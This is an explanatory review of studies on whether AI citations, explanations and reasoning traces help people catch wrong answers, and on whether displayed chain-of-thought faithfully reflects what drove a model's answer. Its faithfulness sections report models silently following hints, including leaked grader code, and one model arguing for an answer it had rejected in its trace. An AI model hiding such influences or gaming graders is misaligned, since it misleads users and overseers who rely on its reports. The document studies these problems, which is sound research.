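*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 from people who had put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and compared the answers. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal rival would win about 55 votes in 100, by the paper's estimate.

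The researchers then checked about 800 conversations to see whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations were associated with winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations were associated with it nearly as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with winning. We would expect this if most voters noticed the citations without reading the sources. The results don't prove that citations caused the wins, because a system that cites more pages may also have found more useful information. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations for this reason.

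Researchers who judge scientific answers seem to want fewer citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the cited sources chose between two answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a wider spread of sources raised its chance by 1.8 points. In a much smaller set, judges with doctoral-level training also marked down answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

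Expertise and access to the sources are the obvious explanations for the difference, but not the only ones. Hou and colleagues adjusted for how much unique content each answer had, to separate the appeal of citations from that of the information that comes with them. Miroyan and colleagues did not do this in the results above. Their users also asked about a wide range of topics, including shopping and the news, while the researchers judged answers about science. The safest conclusion is that a high citation count sometimes impresses people. Developers who train models on ordinary users' votes could therefore reward citations that look convincing but don't support the claims they are attached to.

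### Why links can both help and mislead

People who open a link can see the evidence, while those who don't still take the link as a sign that the answer is reliable. Results from experiments and votes can therefore differ. Whether links reduce overreliance overall depends on how many people open them and how the links affect those who don't.

Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers for which the user opens a link. Let $g$ be the fall in overreliance when users open one, and $h$ the rise in overreliance when they don't, both in percentage points. Links reduce overreliance overall if

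$$c \times g > (1 - c) \times h$$

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 25% of people opened a link, and their overreliance on wrong answers was 17.5 points lower than that of people who saw no links. If the links caused that whole difference, they would have helped overall unless they raised overreliance by more than about 6 points among the people who ignored them. Those people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links. If only 1% of users opened a link, as with AI Overviews, a rise of about 0.2 points among the other 99% would cancel the benefit.

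Nobody has measured $h$ in ordinary use, so it is unclear which side of the line today's chatbots are on. The 1% is an average over all kinds of searches, and people may well open links more often when they are about to take a drug. The evidence that unopened links mislead people comes from ratings, votes and stated confidence, and is weaker than the evidence that opening a good source helps.

The benefit of opening a link also depends on whether the linked page contains the same mistake as the answer. Theta's explanations came from ChatGPT and its links from Perplexity, so a linked page could correct the answer. When a chatbot repeats an error from a web page, a link to that page will seem to confirm the error. If the link leads to an irrelevant page, a user who opens it can at least see that the page doesn't support the claim.

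Adding more links is therefore a poor way to make answers safer. Developers would do better to check that each source supports its claim and to show the supporting sentence next to the claim, so readers can check it more easily. Kim and colleagues also suggest placing the sources above the explanation, since people may look at them less if a fluent explanation has already satisfied them. For the patient, one link that opens the leaflet at its warning about ibuprofen is likely to be more useful than eight links to general articles about blood thinners.

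## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the patient that one ibuprofen tablet is safe with warfarin. Its reasoning might reveal the mistake, for example by showing that the chatbot confused ibuprofen with paracetamol. But the reasoning might also be so fluent that she takes the tablet more confidently than if she had seen only the answer.

An experiment can show which effect is stronger only if its results for right and wrong answers are reported separately. An explanation that makes people accept more of both by the same amount is only persuasive, but it also helps them tell the two apart if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong ones.

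### Reasoning traces for problems people can't solve

Palod and colleagues used problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, because few of their participants could solve them without help. They divided 125 people into five groups. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it in under 250 words, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

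The paper's main results are precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, these two figures also give overreliance:

$$\text{Overreliance} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For example, the group with reasoning traces had a recall of 76.0%, so they accepted 76 of every 100 right answers. Their precision was 57.9%, so those 76 made up 57.9% of everything they accepted. That means they accepted about 131 answers in total, and 55 of them were wrong. The table compares the results of this calculation with the paper's direct counts, which differ slightly.

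| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (counted) | Right answers accepted (counted) | Gap between right and wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 52% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
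| Arguments for and against | 47% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They made as many correct judgements as the group that saw arguments on both sides, which Palod and colleagues present as the only group that got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

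The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the results false trust was lower with both. It was 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments, compared with 47.3% with the answer alone. The phrase "persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided arguments better, since people who read them accepted 3.8 points more of the wrong answers, although they also accepted 13.6 points more of the right ones.

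These differences are all imprecise estimates. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the trace group accepted runs from 44% to 63%. Traces could have made people noticeably better or worse at rejecting errors without this study detecting it. Traces may have helped a little overall, mostly by making people more willing to accept right answers.

Participants' ratings of the traces are better evidence that a trace can be persuasive. Participants had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 35.6% when they said it didn't. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time when they said the trace helped, and 66.7% of the time when they said it didn't. A confusing trace may therefore work as a warning. But participants gave these ratings after deciding, so people who had already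 accepted an answer may have been more willing to call its trace helpful.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues produced the two-sided explanations by asking a second model, DeepSeek V3, for up to 250 words on why an answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be. They compare these explanations to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses.

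In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer gave readers reasons to doubt it by listing mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result, but the AI had made none of them. People who saw such arguments still accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation.

Two-sided arguments had their clearest advantage over one-sided ones. In a regression that accounted for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high for people who saw a one-sided argument as for people who saw a two-sided one. No other group differed significantly from the two-sided group on wrong answers. The two-sided group was significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer, but a simpler comparison of the two groups put the difference anywhere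 from 2.6 points lower to 17 points higher. The regression compared every group with the two-sided one, so it didn't test traces against the answer alone.

Two-sided arguments also lead people to reject more right answers than traces do. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the same rates, about 74% of judgements would be correct with traces and 67% with two-sided arguments. The patient might still prefer two-sided arguments, since a needless call to the pharmacist is far less harmful to her than a serious bleed.

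Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgements for each level of familiarity.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
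| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, and the extra text in traces and two-sided arguments perhaps led some of them to abandon a correct judgement. Everyone else did better with any kind of explanation than with none. Two-sided arguments worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem, and traces worked best for those who could not. Each group made only about 200 judgements across all three columns, so small differences between the explanations probably mean little.

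### When the AI is usually right

An AI that is wrong half the time is useful for studying errors, but most systems people choose to use are right more often. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested advice that was right 73.4% of the time. They gave 257 medical students 15 cases each. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, saw GPT-4o's advice with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. A student's accuracy is the number of points they put on the right drug.

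When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox, but the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points, because right advice was much more common than wrong advice. If $a$ is the share of advice that is right and both effects stay the same, explanations help on average when

$$6.3a > 4.9(1 - a)$$

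which is true whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the average gain would be 5.7 points. The students would still be worse at resisting the few errors that remained, so a hospital that measured only average accuracy would miss the harm.

Half the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and 3.1 points for those who didn't. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to reduce this harm by encouraging caution. They suggest that the probabilities left students unsure and that a convincing explanation then decided their answer.

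The effect also varied by student, with overconfident students who had weak knowledge gaining the most from explanations. Students who knew more and had appropriate doubts gained only 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. With the AI right 73.4% of the time, that is a small net loss. These subgroup results are exploratory, but they suggest that a bad explanation can mislead knowledgeable readers too.

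Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Their 320 participants saw facts about a person, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether that person earned more than a certain income or would pass a school course. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation, while others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, they learned whether they had been right.

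Participants followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The increase was smaller and not quite significant with the persuasive style, and smaller still with the extreme style. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. This breakdown was exploratory too. The share of people who outperformed the AI was 30.0% with predictions alone and 31.2% with neutral explanations, but 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance.

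The two experiments may have had different results because their explanations contained different information. GPT-4o's medical explanations could teach students something about a drug, such as whether doctors normally try it first, while an explanation of why a pupil would probably pass could do little more than repeat the facts about absences and study time that participants already had.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

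People often have information that the AI lacks. For example, a patient might not have told a chatbot that she once had a stomach ulcer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied such cases with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received ratings of a candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also received a rating of personality fit, which affected the correct decision more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

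One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. A second saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with the brief line and 81.7% with three lines. The researchers designed the task so that people with all three ratings should do better than the AI, which made the extra agreement more likely to hurt than help.

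The personality rating improved accuracy in every group, by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues take the smaller gains as evidence that reasoning leads people to rely less on their own knowledge. But each gain is measured from the group's own earlier rounds, when showing the reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy. Higher starting accuracy may therefore explain part of the difference. The agreement figures are stronger evidence because they compare the groups directly.

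In Chan's experiment on predicting loan repayment, explanations complemented what people knew and made their decisions more accurate. People could use an explanation to see whether the AI had probably misread an employment gap. The hiring managers, by contrast, already knew what the AI had missed, and more text about education and experience could not help them decide how much the personality rating should count.

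### Rationales for judgement calls

Many workplaces have no set of correct answers to check decisions against. In a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' 3,002 decisions with those of an expert panel.

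*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on the newest version of the study. Recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators followed those more. The rationales had the most influence when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. As a result, evaluators rejected more entries that the panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person recognises a bad recommendation and goes against it.

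*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the same work by the technology company Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54% for evaluators who worked without AI. If these figures are right, the rationales had little effect on how often evaluators followed the AI overall and mainly changed which recommendations they followed.

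The abstract of an earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports a milder result, in which both groups with AI outperformed evaluators without it and rationales added no further improvement. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without leading to better decisions than bare recommendations. It is less certain that rationales cancelled the benefit of the recommendations. A panel of experts can also be wrong about which health projects deserve to advance, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

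*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the original working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separates objective criteria, which evaluators could settle with facts, from subjective ones, which called for personal judgement. Rationales made evaluators 12 points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria but had no significant effect on objective ones. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. A well-written argument seems to persuade readers most when they have little to check it against.

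### Which errors do readers miss?

Participants in these experiments judged an answer or made a decision, so the results don't show whether they noticed anything wrong in the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked about this directly. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and put one of three kinds of error into the rest. An omission removed an important step, a contradiction made the reasoning conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or text.

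Each of the 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
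| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers found most contradictions and invented details but missed about 60% of omissions. Their real ability to spot omissions may be lower still, since 15.5% of participants reported an error when there was none. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to think of what should have been there, rather than notice something wrong in the text. Some participants may also have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they did not overlook an error. Being asked about errors probably made people more alert than they would be when reading a chatbot's answer at home.

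Omissions were also the most common type of error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models. When asked the same question as the human participants, these models found only 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In one test, telling a model to look for missing steps raised its detection of omissions to 90%, but it then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

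People who agreed more with the system's verdict trusted the system much more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error. Readers who like the verdict may check the reasoning less closely, or readers who notice an error may lose faith in the verdict. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not control who agreed. People who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost as high as people who read reasoning with no error.

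Tone also affected how often participants reported errors. The researchers added phrases such as "without doubt" to some of the reasoning and words such as "perhaps" to other reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged reasoning and 40.5% of the confident reasoning, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include reasoning with no errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms. Moral questions are also an especially hard test, because readers can't look up the right answer.

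### Why explanations persuade

One proposed mechanism is that people treat a coherent explanation as evidence that the answer is right. Khanna and colleagues express this as a formula for how a student's belief changes. For a choice among five drugs, the odds that the student gives to the AI's recommendation become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{4\mu}{1-\mu} \times e^{\lambda q}$$

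where $\mu$ is the AI's accuracy, $q$ is how good the explanation seems and $\lambda$ is how strongly the student responds to that. Suppose a student has no idea which drug is right and gives each one 20%. If the AI is right 73% of the time, its recommendation alone should raise her belief in that drug to 73%. If a good explanation then doubles the odds, her belief rises to 84%, although the AI is no more reliable than before.

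According to the formula, explanations push people equally towards right and wrong advice if the explanations of both seem equally good on average. Khanna and colleagues assume that they do, because a language model writes its explanation without information about whether its recommendation is right. This is plausible for explanations written only to justify an answer, but it may be less true of reasoning traces. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, traces raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones, as we would expect if the traces behind wrong answers seemed less convincing.

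An explanation doesn't need to be especially persuasive to make people rely on the AI more. Marusich and colleagues found the largest increase in reliance with neutral wording, and the extreme style may have put people off. In the 2025 version of the field experiment, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Ordinary fluent prose may already be coherent enough to have this effect.

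People may also mistake length for confidence. In the earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answers. But in the hiring experiment, three lines of reasoning produced almost the same agreement as one. The two results are compatible if length affects how sure people feel more than what they decide, or if even a short explanation makes an answer look carefully considered. Either way, shortening an explanation may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

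Finally, a ready-made explanation saves effort. The newest version of the field experiment, as Wright quotes it, describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This fits the maze studies, in which people checked an answer only when the explanation made checking easy. But saved effort cannot be the only reason explanations persuade people, because participants in the hiring experiment had already worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's reasoning, and it still moved them towards the AI's answer.

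### When does the reasoning help?

Reasoning is most likely to help when readers can check its steps against something other than the text, as they could with the highlighted maze routes. In the field experiment, evaluators who clicked more on recommendations to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny. However, people who already disagreed may have clicked more, and an override is not always correct.

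Professional knowledge can provide a similar check. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study of skin diagnosis in which plausible explanations convinced people without clinical knowledge. Trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement, and they more often used explanations to question their own decisions. The explanations were still not particularly good at improving their diagnoses. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study, who had some training but less experience, were easier to mislead. Knowledge probably helps most when readers trust it enough to reject a wrong answer that is well argued.

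Reasoning can also help when it makes an error visible, as contradictions did for most of Park and colleagues' participants. But noticing an error only helps if readers act on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but still accepted most of them.

Readers can miss such clues in a long trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) divided traces from DeepSeek R1 into labelled stages with short summaries, which readers could open to see the original text. In a test with 18 people, participants described the model's strategy better with this layout than with plain text, and found the task easier. One compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". With plain text, the typical participant misjudged the share of the trace spent on checking the model's work by 14.6 percentage points. With the new layout,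 their answers were nearly perfect, as expected, because it displayed that share. Understanding a trace better should make errors easier to find, but these results don't show that people found more of them.

A clearer layout would also do little to help people notice omissions. If the chatbot's reasoning confuses ibuprofen with paracetamol, the patient has a fair chance of noticing, because she can read the name on the packet. She is less likely to notice that it discusses only her stomach and never mentions clotting, because every sentence she reads may be true. An argument against the answer or a second model instructed to look for gaps could supply the missing point, but both would sometimes raise doubts about good advice.

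## Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose the patient writes, "I think one ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, but what do you think?" The chatbot agrees, and its reasoning discusses the dose and how briefly she would take it. Her opinion may have determined the answer without appearing in that reasoning. She can't find this out by reading more closely, but researchers can by asking the same question with and without the opinion and comparing the answers.

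### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning trace in those cases mentions the hint.

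$$\text{Mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Say a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, it switches to the hinted option on 240 of them, and its displayed reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of those cases. The mention rate is 90/240, or 37.5%.

Some of those 240 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Switches to the other options show roughly how many. If the model also moved to one of the two remaining options 80 times, and chance switches spread evenly, each option attracts about 40 of them, including the hinted one. That leaves 200 switches due to the hint, and a corrected rate of 90/200, or 45%. With $n$ options, $s$ switches to the hinted option, $t$ switches to any other option and $m$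 traces that mention the hint,

$$\text{Corrected rate} = \frac{m}{s - \dfrac{t}{n-2}}$$

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that repeated the test on thirty models, found that chance switches don't spread evenly when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only change the answer to a question that the model first got wrong, and on a second attempt the model often finds the right answer by itself. The hint then had no influence for the trace to mention, but the test still counts the trace as unfaithful. Redwood put these questions to each model five times without a hint and dropped any that the model answered correctly at least once. That removed about 41% of the questions and raised the mention rate for correct hints in almost every model.

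*CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using only wrong hints, on questions that the model first answered correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### How often do traces mention the hint?

The best-known results date from 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found mention rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both.

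Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and 7,161 of the traces (69.7%) acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. These figures include no correction for chance. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

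| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Traces mentioned leaked answers more often than social pressure, although social pressure is the influence that an ordinary user is more likely to exert.

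DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in Young's test, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of "acknowledge". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that put R1's score at 59%.

The definition matters because another language model usually judges whether a trace acknowledges the hint. In a companion study, Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same traces and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces and another in 53.9%. Redwood couldn't reproduce the Anthropic figure for R1 with a recent model as the judge, but came close with Claude 3 Opus, which dates from the period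 of the original study.

One of Redwood's transcripts shows how judges can disagree. R1 had to choose the next step for a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who was refusing insulin. The prompt contained a piece of code, apparently from the grader, that marked "seek a legal guardian" as the right answer. In its trace, R1 mentioned the code several times but kept returning to a different option, offering insulin and respecting her refusal, and finally decided to respect her refusal. Its final answer was instead that the hospital should seek a guardian. R1 supported this with a tidy argument about her isolation and the hospital's liability, and didn't mention the code.

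Claude Opus 4.8 judged this reasoning faithful because the trace mentioned the code and R1 had favoured the other option without the code. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because R1 argued against using the code in the trace. Anyone who read the full trace would at least have known about the code, while someone who read only the answer would have seen a confident case for a choice that R1 had rejected in its trace.

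Young found the same gap between traces and answers on a larger scale. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but final answers may leave out most of the trace anyway, and a keyword search is crude. Either way, the justification in an answer is a worse guide to hidden influences than the trace.

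### Results for newer models

Anthropic had written in its reports on newer models that the hint test no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. Redwood found that the models still use hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. All thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini, followed some wrong hints. A user's mistaken opinion hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, but code that seemed to leak the answer affected them far more than any other wrong hint did.

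All thirty models also mentioned wrong hints more reliably than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood removed the questions that models could solve on another try. This is better for users than the reverse, because wrong hints do the harm. But the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them. Redwood could see only summarized reasoning from all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, so the full reasoning may have included some mentions that the summaries left out.

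Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate of 20.7% for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it counts every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the trace doesn't conceal anything about how the model reached its answer.

Mehta also tried instructing models to report any hint. The models reported every hint, but they also appeared to report hints on 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so some of the apparent reports on questions without hints may have been statements that there was no hint. Even so, a user who asks a chatbot what influenced its answer cannot assume that the reply is accurate.

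### Other tests of faithfulness

The hint test developed from experiments that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe them, the researchers arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

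These experiments show whether the text mentions one planted influence, but not whether the written steps affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested that in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or inserting mistakes, then having the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that changed. According to Young, they found that this dependence varied substantially between tasks.

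A model may have used a reasoning step even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can have several routes to the same result. For example, a model that has also memorised the square root of 144 may still answer 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". An answer can also change because the altered text is so unusual that it confuses the model, which doesn't show that the model relied on the original step.

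In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting anything, so their method can find unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. It compares answers to paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers swapped. If a model answers yes both times and argues from the rivers' lengths each time, at least one argument doesn't reflect the facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) attributes such contradictions to an implicit bias towards "yes" or "no". A single contradiction might be a random mistake, so the evidence has to come from a consistent preference for one word across many pairs.

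A more direct method compares the text with activity inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model looked up the rough result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the finding supports Sarkar's argument about post-hoc explanations more than it counts against reasoning traces.

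The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports more recent evidence of what models leave out of their traces, taken from Anthropic's system card of June 2026. In coding tasks with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes contained signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the task as graded, and the model almost never wrote this down. This is a second-hand account of one developer's tests, and outsiders can rarely repeat these tests on commercial models because they can't see the internal activity.

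### The case against treating traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's displayed reasoning doesn't by itself explain how it reached its answer. To count as an explanation, they say, the written steps must be sound, influence the answer and include all the relevant causes. The steps should give enough detail to understand or predict what the model does, but they don't have to describe every internal calculation.

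Traces can fail each of these requirements. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct length, 13 cm, without noting the correction. It may include steps that didn't affect the answer, or omit a hint that did. Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a model performs many calculations in parallel, while text can present only one step at a time. A trace therefore usually follows one route to the answer and leaves out the others.

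They worry that people treat traces as explanations anyway. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an incomplete account is not necessarily false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

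Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let $p(\text{question}, \text{trace})$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, $x$ the plain question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes for each. Averaged over many questions,

$$\text{Direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{Effect through the trace} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

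Suppose a model has a 10% probability of giving the hinted answer when it sees the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. If adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 30%, the hint's direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the plain question but substituting the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it to 35%, the effect through the trace is 25 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

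*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two types of unfaithful trace: steps that a model constructs to support an answer it has already settled on, and steps that look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Many of Zaman and Srivastava's traces fit neither description well, because the hint influenced the steps and the steps then influenced the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* makes a similar argument and suggests that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help them with the task. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint could change how the reasoning begins, affect how the model weighs the evidence at the end, or add a slight bias throughout.

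This is a good reason not to dismiss such traces as fiction, but it doesn't help the patient. If her opinion biased every step slightly towards "safe", the steps contributed to the answer, but she still can't see that her opinion biased them.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that generating more traces for the same question sometimes produces one that mentions the hint. With 16 attempts, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with other kinds of hint. A chatbot user normally sees only one trace. The AI judge in this study was also poor at recognising mentions, although the comparison with other tests still held when the researchers excluded every trace containing any of the hint's words.

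### When a model needs the written steps

Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out the steps. The trace must then contain some of the real computation, so it should be harder for the model to hide an influence. Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 using simple hints, which stated the answer, and complex hints, which required arithmetic to work it out.

Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. When given a simple hint, models silently chose its answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer without a hint, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the arithmetic.

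The result supports the idea, but the main test used only 60 questions. Dhoot also notes that models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to use them. Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out multiplications such as 381 × 350, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Future models may be able to do more without writing out the steps.

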